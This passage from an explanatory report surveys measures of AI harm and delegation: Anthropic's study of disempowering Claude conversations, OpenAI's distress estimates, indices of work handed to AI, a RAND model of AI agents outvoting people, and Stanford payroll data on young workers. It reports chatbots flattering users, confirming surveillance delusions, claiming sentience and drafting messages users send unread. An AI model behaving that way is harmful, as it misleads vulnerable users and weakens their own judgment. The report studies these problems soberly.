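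3. **Summarising.** The larger model described the behaviour in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions. A model then summarised each group without identifying anyone, and the researchers read these summaries.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. The within-one-level test is easy to pass, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe conversations.

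Rare labels need a much stricter check. The severe rate for reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of these conversations as severe, its errors alone could account for the whole figure. A test on 50 conversations is far too small to rule out such an error rate. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screen erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

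When they read the summaries, the researchers found one systematic mistake. Among 539 conversations flagged for authority projection, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with the user playing the master and the chatbot the servant. The researchers present their results as a broad picture of how people use Claude and warn against treating the rates as precise.

### Topics and user ratings

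About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (about 9.5% in Anthropic's own chart). The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much of Claude's use is programming. If programmers moved to another product, the overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations stayed the same.

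In conversations with potential for reality distortion, the chatbot more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed than invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. For instance, it answered "CONFIRMED" to claims of surveillance by intelligence services. In other conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and appeared to send the replies word for word. Most users sought this kind of answer, and few pushed back.

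Claude's users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for lost judgment. The share fell below average when the transcript contained signs that users had acted on the chatbot's value judgments or advice, often with regret. The result for value judgments is weaker because the researchers had found no clear example of such a case with which to check that classifier. Users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still gave above-average ratings.

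A company that relied on satisfaction scores to detect this kind of harm could therefore mistake it for success. Such scores also influence training, because developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so training on its scores alone would probably not remove the problem.

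### Why potential is not measured harm

Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions could disempower that patient, but most patients are better off for seeing one. Similarly, a user may ask Claude whether to leave a partner, get a blunt answer, and then talk to a sister and decide independently, but the transcript would look the same if the user had just obeyed.

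The classifier also has only the user's side of a story. Its instructions give an example of severe reality distortion in which a user suspects their husband of poisoning them. The chatbot calls the concern "very serious" and urges the user to leave at once, without checking the facts. The classifier cannot tell from the chat whether this advice helped destroy a marriage over a false suspicion or may have saved a life.

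The study came closer to measuring harm when it counted "actualized" cases, in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Actualized reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) and actualized action distortion in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%). Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a decision never return to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but it assumes that the classifier seldom flags regret or false belief where there is none, and they checked the classifier against only a handful of examples.

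Other researchers have started with people who say they were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Declarations of romantic interest and messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, in which the median duration of use was 12 months. Neither study can show how common such harm is, because neither includes ordinary users for comparison. But both suggest that it can develop over many conversations, whereas Anthropic's study examined each conversation in isolation.

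### The reported rise during 2025

Anthropic also reported that potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The sample of 1.5 million conversations covered only one week, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. The researchers therefore measured the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. In this set, the rates of moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

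Rated conversations are not typical. The screen that passed 7% of ordinary conversations passed about 22% of a sample of rated ones. People's reasons for rating conversations can also change. In an invented example, users rate 1,000 conversations in one year, 600 of them because Claude made a basic mistake, and 20 of the 1,000 have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the number of mistakes the next year, users rate only 700 conversations. The share with disempowerment potential then rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though the number is still 20.

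A shift in topics explains at most part of the rise. Conversations in the six riskiest areas became more common, but the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within those areas. Changes within a topic could still contribute to the rise, for example if people going through a divorce joined those asking for dating tips.

New users may have behaved differently from earlier ones. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed nearly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of all tasks, but most of the shift came from newcomers, and individual users changed their habits very little. The study covered another product and did not measure distress, so it cannot explain the rise at Anthropic, but it shows how easily a trend in the averages can be mistaken for a change in individual behavior.

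Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, which would raise the measured rate without any new harm. Signs of vulnerability in the rated conversations increased substantially, and Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became that much harder in a year.

The last possible cause of the increase is a change in the chatbot itself. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, and the researchers would have expected a sudden jump if the new models were the only cause. A more direct test would give the old and new models the same conversations and compare their replies, so that changes in the users could not affect the result.

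Anthropic has since run a roughly similar test for a different behaviour, sycophancy, which is excessive agreement and praise. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then had newer models continue real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Because the conversations were chosen for older models' failures, this comparison may overstate the improvement.

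These figures cannot extend the trend from the earlier study because they measure the chatbot's flattery rather than the user's loss of judgment, and the 9% is a share of guidance conversations only. Tracking a trend reliably would require running the same classifier on regular random samples of ordinary conversations. Whenever a company improved the classifier, it would have to run the old and new versions side by side for a time.

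### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI has published estimates of distress itself. The suicide figure that Mengesha and colleagues used comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show certain warning signs in a given week. The company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, noted. Even a tiny share of so many people is a large number:

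800,000,000 × 0.07% = 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reached the same totals. Adding the rows together would count some users more than once, because some show more than one sign. Converting the weekly figures into yearly ones requires knowing how often the same people reappear. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could range from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

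False alarms are a bigger problem for rare conditions than for common ones. At a rate of 0.07%, OpenAI's system would flag 700 out of a million users. If it wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 users who had no such symptoms, about 500 of those 700 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, but it gives no rate for either kind of error. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard for checking such a system. The raters of the 185 reports reached a kappa of only 0.52 on whether delusions were present at all.

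OpenAI's estimates are also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. If each Claude user had 20 conversations a week, and severe reality distortion potential occurred at random in 1 in 1,300 conversations, about 1.5% of users would encounter it each week. If a few heavy users accounted for most cases, the share would be far lower. Gomez and colleagues warn that the two companies' categories only partly overlap, so nobody can combine them until the industry agrees on definitions. Even their own paper blurs two categories by describing the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counts separately.

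### The missing baseline

Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or thoughts of suicide, whether or not they use a chatbot. OpenAI does not estimate how many users would show such signs anyway. Surveys of mental health cannot fill the gap directly, because they usually ask about a longer period and put the question to everyone. In chat logs, the figure depends on what users choose to reveal:

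share flagged = (share in distress × share of them who reveal it × share of those detected) + false alarms

Even if detection were error-free, a result of 0.15% could mean that 1% of users were planning suicide that week and 15% of them mentioned it, or that 0.2% were planning suicide and 75% of them mentioned it. The first case would be a much larger public health problem, but researchers could not tell the two apart from the logs alone.

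Researchers can better assess what chat logs reveal about distress by combining them with an independent measure of it. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), participants supplied their past conversations and answered a standard depression questionnaire. Those who scored 10 or more sought support in 19.8% of their conversations about health, compared with 12.5% for the others. The logs therefore contain some information about distress, but even in the more depressed group, about four in five health conversations included no request for support.

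A baseline also needs people who do not use chatbots. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) compare using platform data to studying smoking only among people who buy cigarettes. In a representative US survey they cite, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, which leaves a large comparison group. But they know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

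Even if chatbot users were more distressed than similar non-users, their distress could be a cause of their chatbot use or a result of it. Lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to, and some may feel better for it. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know how distressed people were before they started using chatbots.

Psychiatric clinics could provide a check that does not depend on chat logs by counting first episodes of psychosis, as the CDC's network counts fevers. If chatbots make healthy people ill, and do not merely shape the delusions of people who would have become ill anyway, the total number of first episodes should rise. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were first episodes. Cases from a single centre cannot show such a rise, and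 the high share may simply reflect that first-episode patients are younger and use chatbots more.

### Who should have access to the logs

Developers can see the conversations but not what happens to the user afterwards, while doctors and families can see what happens but usually not the conversations. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting, because the developers who could notice a danger first have the least incentive to disclose it.

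Parikh and colleagues compare AI companies with drug companies, which must monitor their products after sale. They call for mandatory data-sharing, independent audits, and "AI exposure registries" modelled on the networks that track drug side effects. A study they outline shows what information such a registry might need. Researchers would recruit teenagers without a history of depression, record their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app logs, and count how many became depressed. They would need to adjust for earlier mental health, social and economic background, friendships and social media use. The chatbot would probably change during the year, so two teenagers who used it equally often might not have had the same exposure.

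Giving outside researchers access to chat logs raises serious privacy problems. The logs contain descriptions of abuse, illness and suicide plans, and a writer may be identifiable even without a name if the text mentions their job, town and divorce. Companies could keep the logs, run outside researchers' analyses themselves and share only the totals. Sharma and colleagues have published their classifier's instructions, so other developers could already apply them to their own products. But outsiders who receive only totals cannot check whether the conversations were labelled correctly. Somebody independent has to read at least a sample of them, with the users' consent or under strict legal controls.

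Deleting conversations quickly protects users, but it also destroys the record of what was normal before. Anthropic's trend is based on rated conversations because the company retains data for a limited time. A registry would conflict more directly with such a policy because it has to follow identifiable people for years.

Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, since logs show what customers use a product for and where it fails. Microsoft has not released its Copilot data, and Hicke and Tomlinson reported several measures only relative to the first day of their study. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep raw logs from competitors, but a weak reason to keep them from auditors, who can be bound to confidentiality. Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's estimates brought it unwelcome headlines that it would have avoided by publishing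 nothing.

Companies that publish can choose what to report and when. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered that release alongside a report that the product's alerts to parents had failed. Usage figures alone would not reveal that kind of problem.

Researchers without access to chatbot companies' logs have to rely on people who share their chats. WildChat is a public collection of 4.8 million conversations from users who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains unusually many expert users and that a large share of its requests appear automated, so it does not represent ordinary use. Studies that ask volunteers for their complete histories have clearer consent and can add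 health questionnaires. However, someone who believes that the chatbot is a persecuted friend, or that intelligence services are reading every message, is unlikely to volunteer.

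## Indices of work and decisions handed to AI

Anthropic also uses Claude conversations to estimate how much work people hand to AI, and other researchers have published or proposed measures of the same shift. "Handing work to AI" can mean several things. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software itself, might be able to compare a firm's ledger with its bank statements every month. The firm's accountant might or might not give it the job, and might then check the result or file it unchecked.

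Capability, handover and checking need to be measured separately. A better model raises capability at once, while handover also depends on prices, rules and habit. Checking can fall while the other two stay the same, for instance if a firm doubles the workload of the accountant who checks the AI's work. Delegation in the full sense means handing over a task or decision with little or no independent checking, so figures for capability or handover alone cannot measure it.

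### What agents could take over

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) introduces the Agent Delegability Index, which covers most of the world and estimates what AI agents could technically do, regardless of what employers choose or the law allows. The estimates are based on agents available to the public in October 2026, which can browse the web, run code and operate a computer but have no body.

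The researchers started from O\*NET, a US database that describes occupations in 18,796 short task statements. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every statement on a four-level scale. When the two ratings differed, as they did for about a third of the tasks, the researchers used the lower one.

| Level | What an agent can do | Share of task statements |
|---|---|---|
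| No meaningful role | It cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | It helps step by step, but a person produces the result | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | It does substantial steps alone, but a person must do an essential step or review and correct the work | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | It does the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

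The models also identified barriers to handing a task to AI: the need for physical presence, legal accountability, personal trust, or access to systems and places that an agent would not normally reach. A radiology report, for example, needs a licensed radiologist's signature.

Three further steps turn these ratings into a figure for each country.

1. **From tasks to occupations.** Each task gets a weight within its occupation, equal to its importance multiplied by its frequency in surveys of US workers. An occupation's score is the total weight of its tasks at partial or full delegation.
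2. **From US to international occupations.** Most countries use a different classification of jobs from the American one, so the researchers carried the scores over to 433 international occupational groups with published conversion tables.
3. **From occupations to countries.** They averaged the scores, counting each group in proportion to the number of people who work in it. The employment figures cover 146 countries and 2.3 billion workers.

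In an invented example, half of a clerk's task weight is partly delegable and another fifth fully delegable, so clerks score 70%. Farm labourers score 10%. A country where 40% of workers are clerks and 60% are farm labourers then scores:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%

The researchers found that 35.2% of task time worldwide could be at least partly delegated to AI agents, and 2.5% fully. The first figure ranges from 22.5% in low-income countries to 48.7% in high-income ones. They applied the same American task ratings to every country, so this gap arises almost entirely because poorer countries have more farmers, builders and labourers. It does not mean that agents do the same job worse in a poor country.

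"Task time" is a loose term because the weights combine importance and frequency rather than measured hours. A task also counts in full even if a person must still do part of it. When the researchers counted only the portion of each task that the models estimated an agent could do, the world figure was 29.5%.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño ran a placebo test to check that the scores were not an accident of how tasks are grouped into occupations. They shuffled the ratings among occupations 1,000 times, keeping each occupation's number of tasks and weights the same. The real scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with an average of 0.09 for the shuffled scores. If the ratings had nothing to do with occupation, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand times.

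The placebo test rules out random ratings, but it cannot show that the ratings are correct. For example, a rater who labeled all keyboard tasks, and only those, as delegable would pass easily.

The world figure depends heavily on which model rates the tasks. It is 35.3% with Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% with Haiku's. Ratings also changed with the wording of the instructions. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable under neutral instructions, but 56.8% when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools. The researchers' margin of error, 33.9% to 36.7%, accounts only for the sampling of tasks, not for the choice of model or instructions.

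A group of people led by one of the two researchers also rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. They rated 50 tasks fully delegable, but the models had rated 42 of those only partly delegable. The people and the models mostly agreed that an agent could do these tasks, but disagreed about whether someone still had to check the result. Even an estimate of capability therefore depends partly on a judgment about whether the work needs checking.

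The index ranks occupations much as existing occupational exposure scores do. Those scores, published earlier by economists, estimate how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño stated in advance that a correlation above 0.80 with such scores would mean their index added little, and the correlation with the best-known set was 0.93. The index does add the levels, the barriers and the coverage of countries. Its correlation with observed use of Claude across occupations was only 0.69, so what AI can do is a mediocre guide to how much work people hand over to it.

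### What people hand over

The data on observed use come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that Anthropic began in early 2025. Anthropic describes its main distinction as whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". A model reads anonymised conversations and assigns each to one of five patterns, which fall into two groups:

- **Automation**, or handing over the whole task. In the "directive" pattern, the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with little back-and-forth ("translate this document"). In a "feedback loop", the user asks for a result and then for changes to it ("edit this email", then "make it more casual").
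- **Augmentation**, or working on the task together with the system. The user refines a piece of work with Claude over several rounds, asks for explanations in order to learn, or asks for feedback on work already done.

Economists who study young workers' jobs have since used the same split. The table gives the shares for Claude.ai, the consumer product. A few per cent of conversations fall into neither group. The figures up to November 2025 come from the January 2026 edition, in which Anthropic (2026) reported some of them as changes from the previous edition. The February figures come from *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March edition.

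| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | not given |

Use of the directive pattern, in which people hand over whole tasks, rose sharply in August 2025, but more than half of the increase had gone three months later. Anthropic concluded that the trend towards automation was real but slower than the August spike had made it appear, and suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory had encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. Automation rose by three percentage points over the 13 months, but each sample covered only seven days, so a school holiday or an advertising campaign could have moved the shares by as much. The February sample, for example, overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl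 advertisements, which attracted many first-time users.

People can also hand over more work while the automation share falls. Suppose 45 of 100 chat conversations are automated, and users then move ten of those 45 to a separate coding agent. The automated share of chat conversations falls to 35 of 90, or 39%, although nobody has taken any work back from AI. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic described a similar shift of coding work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, its programming agent, whose traffic appears in the data on software that connects directly to Claude.

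In the second set of data, which covers businesses and developers, Anthropic classified 77% of use as automation in September 2025, but the share had fallen sharply by February 2026. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, which the classifier treats as distinct tasks, so PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributed the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. A programmer who gives an agent an afternoon's work may therefore add dozens of items to the data, while someone who asks for one translation adds only one.

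The June 2026 edition gives no new overall split in its main text, but it has a better measure of how much people hand over to AI. A classifier rated how much Claude could decide for itself, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Anthropic (2026) found that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people giving Claude more freedom on the same kinds of work. For example, the median chat or office conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

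None of these measures shows whether users check what they get. A conversation counts as automation when someone asks for a more casual version of an email, even though that person has clearly read the first draft. If a student asks for an explanation and believes all of it, the conversation is still classed as augmentation.

Claude's users also differ from the wider workforce. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations make up about a third of Claude.ai conversations, but those occupations account for 4% of US employment. In the survey that Anthropic linked to usage data in 2026, 12% of respondents were women. The index leaves out the use of other companies' chatbots and businesses' use of Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. It can show how Claude's users divide their work and whether the same kind of task involves less human input than before, but not what share of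 a country's work people have handed to AI.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that countries with a higher delegability score use Claude more, with a correlation of 0.86 across 101 countries. They warn that the ratings came from Anthropic's models and the usage from Anthropic's customers, so part of the correlation may reflect shared assumptions about what these models are good for, rather than confirm both indices.

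### Whether anyone still checks

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. By this definition, a person who asks a chatbot what a symptom might mean is not delegating merely by asking, but may be if they cancel a doctor's appointment because of the answer.

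Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most studies measure whether people intend to use AI for advice, are willing to, or say that they do, and that few observe what people go on to decide. Research on older kinds of automation gives no simple answer either, because some people trust a machine too much and others reject it after seeing one mistake.

They also warn that keeping a person in the process does not guarantee human control. If a reviewer must approve hundreds of decisions a day, and the system supplies both the options and the recommended choice, approval becomes a formality. To have real control, the reviewer needs time, information, a reason to object and enough attention to find faults.

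Working time is the easiest of these indices to measure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If an employee had ten hours of a 40-hour week for reading, at least half of the output would go unread.

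Output that nobody reads may still be checked, since Anthropic's employees have turned to building tools that monitor the agents. Few firms have organised their work around AI as thoroughly as Anthropic. But any office could compare the time needed to read its AI output with the time its staff have available, and so estimate the most they could be reading, whatever the firm's rules require.

A more direct test would be to plant known errors in AI output and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services already test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

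### People who vote but no longer decide

When a group makes a decision, influence depends on the voting rules as well as on attention. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse this using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any member would end this power.

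Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose influence: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems control which options reach the people who decide. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

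People can stay on a committee but lose influence over its decisions. In an invented example, a bank's committee of three people approves large loans by majority vote, so any two of them can decide. The bank then adds four AI agents with one vote each, and a majority now takes four of the seven votes. The last column of the table gives the chance that one person's vote changes the outcome, if each independent voter is equally likely to vote yes or no.

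| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Those that include a person | Chance that one person's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Three people and four independent AI agents | 35 | 34 | 31% |
| Three people and four copies of one AI model that always vote alike | 1 | 0 | 0% |

In a group of three people and four independent AI agents, a person's vote decides the outcome when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of 64 possible cases. If the four agents are instead copies that vote together, the three people still attend, speak and vote, but the copies always form a majority. They act as a single voter that wins every time, which is the end state of the RAND model.

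The committee's rulebook would be the same in the last two rows of the table, so an auditor who used only the rulebook would find a person in 34 of the 35 coalitions in both cases. To tell the two committees apart, the auditor would need voting records that show how often the agents disagree with each other. Agents from different developers might also vote alike if their training had been similar.

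Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The bank could require that every approval by the loan committee include at least one person's vote. The three people could then block a loan if they all voted against it, but they still could not approve one that the AI agents opposed. Under this rule, each person's vote would decide the outcome in one case out of eight.

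Such a rule guarantees people a vote but doesn't require them to check what the AI recommends. Three people who held all the votes and approved every recommendation would have a perfect score on coalition membership. The score would also stay perfect if an AI system cut 200 loan applications to five before the committee met. An auditor could discover this loss of influence only by examining the 195 applications that the committee never saw.

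The coalition metrics suit boards, courts and legislatures, which have written rules on who decides. They are harder to apply to a market, where millions of purchases determine what firms produce without a vote. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people. Returning them would require organisations to keep the necessary expertise.

### A public dashboard and a proposed index of power

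*Tracking AI Influence* is a public website inspired by the gradual disempowerment argument. It presents three indicators and a feed of recent news to monitor AI's growing influence over the economy, culture and society. This kind of influence consists mostly of people handing work and decisions to AI. To capture checking as well, an indicator would have to record how often people examine or overrule AI output. The news feed can supply examples of any of the three quantities but cannot measure them, for the same reason that news-based incident databases cannot measure harm.

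Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper, propose to measure something different: the power that groups of people gain over each other through AI. They suggest four groups to begin with, namely academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, the index would describe six aspects of one group's power over the other:

- its resources, such as data, money and computing power
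- the means by which it uses them, such as passing a law or funding research
- which of the other group's actions it can affect
- how far it changes the probability of those actions
- what exerting the influence costs it
- what complying or refusing costs the other group

The index has no data yet. Kim and colleagues recommend using the Delphi method to decide its contents. In this method, experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of everyone's views between rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop prominent participants from dominating, which is a danger when technology companies and advocacy groups sit on the same panel to discuss power.

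Most of these aspects do not measure capability, handover or checking. A company's computing power may help it build more capable models, but it does not show what those models can do or who relies on them. The change in probability is the closest to a measure of checking. If a company's chatbot recommended one of two equally good pension plans, and the share of users choosing that plan rose from 50% to 80%, many of them were probably following the advice without comparing the plans.

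Kim and colleagues deliberately exclude the power of algorithms themselves from their power index. This limits it as a measure of gradual disempowerment, but the index captures something the other indices miss. If a government let one company's software decide who receives disability benefits, an index of decisions handed to AI would rise whether officials still set the criteria or the company now did. The power index should rise only if the company had gained influence over the government.

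## Payroll data on young workers: the Stanford indicators

Employment data come closer to measuring harm than delegation data do, because people lose income and experience when jobs disappear, while delegation can increase without leaving anyone worse off. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a public set of indicators. The best known, the Canaries Dashboard, follows young workers in jobs that AI could do. It is named after the birds that coal miners took underground because poisonous gas affected them first. The lab intends it as a sentinel indicator, because entry-level jobs in these occupations should shrink early if AI is going to displace workers widely.

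### How the Canaries Dashboard works

The lab gets its data from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six US workers. The lab prepares the data in four steps.

1. **Firms.** The researchers keep only firms that have used ADP for the whole of the past five years, which left 25,000 at launch. This "balanced sample" prevents growth in ADP's customer list from looking like growth in employment. It also leaves out every start-up and every firm that closed.
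2. **Occupations.** They match workers to more than 730 occupations and drop anyone they cannot match. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the sample contained 4.6 million workers.
3. **Occupational exposure scores.** They rank the occupations by one set of these scores, published in 2024, and divide them into fifths. Proofreaders and computer programmers are among the most exposed in the examples that Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, gives. Bus mechanics and power-line installers are among the least.
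4. **Age.** They split each fifth by age and follow the number of employees in each group from November 2022.

Each fifth contains the same number of occupations but a different number of workers. The most exposed fifth accounted for 38.3% of employment in the sample and the least exposed for 6.4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the total, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the overall figure.

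The lab's June 2026 update, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), gives these average yearly changes in employment since the release of ChatGPT:

| | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

Over the 41 months to April 2026, the two rates for young workers compound to a rise of about 7% and a fall of about 12%.

### How large the gap is

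The dashboard grew out of a paper that three economists first released in August 2025 and have revised several times. In the latest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compare the two most exposed fifths with the other three. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the first group fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the second it grew by about 10%:

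shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. The two most exposed fifths of occupations had employed about 57% of the age group. Their decline reduced the group's employment by roughly six percentage points, and growth in other occupations made up about four. Employment at ages 35 to 40 rose by 11%. The harm from this shift depends partly on what the people who would have become programmers are doing instead, which the dashboard does not track.

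Firms did not dismiss young workers in unusual numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people left exposed jobs less often than before, and that the gap opened because firms hired fewer of them. Neither layoff counts nor base pay data would have revealed the drop in hiring. Base pay barely differed between more and less exposed jobs, although the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares. Unemployment statistics have not shown it either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

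### Later updates

ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reports the main figures every month. *Canaries Dashboard* reported that in June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year earlier. The year-over-year decline was 3% in July, which Richardson described as the 34th straight month of contraction. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months.

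The long run of declines is weaker evidence than it seems. Each figure compares a month with the same month a year before, so consecutive figures cover 11 of the same 12 months, and one bad winter can produce a year of negative figures. The improvement from June to July is equally hard to interpret because the five-year window moves forward each month, which can change the firms in the sample.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab last updated the dashboard on October 21, 2026, and now breaks the figures down by sex. Over the past year, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 5.4% for women aged 22 to 25 and by 3.1% for men. In the least exposed fifth, it fell by 3.6% for women and rose by 1.1% for men. The gap between the two fifths was 4.2 points for young men and 1.8 for young women. Few people work in the least exposed fifth, so these one-year figures may be noisy, but because young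 women's employment fell even there, something other than AI is probably holding it back as well.

### Automation and augmentation

The strongest evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. The researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index to find what share of the Claude conversations related to each occupation counted as automation and what share counted as augmentation. On the dashboard, young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations with a high automation share. Their employment had no clear relationship with the augmentation share.

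Brynjolfsson and colleagues also entered automation, augmentation and total use into one regression to estimate the separate contribution of each. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. The difference was about four points at ages 26 to 30 and less than one point above age 50. Augmentation made no detectable difference to employment growth among the youngest workers, but employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster in occupations where it was common. Later editions of the index gave similar results. Higher interest rates or a bad year for hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

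The Stanford researchers suggest that AI replaces "codified" knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures and which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have "tacit" knowledge, gained through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the relationship was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how many workers had degrees.

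### What happens to the gap under different controls

Occupations whose work AI can do differ from the rest in many other ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with statistical controls, which in effect compare occupations that are alike in some respect. The table shows how far employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers firms that have been in the data since 2018.

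| Controls | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 |

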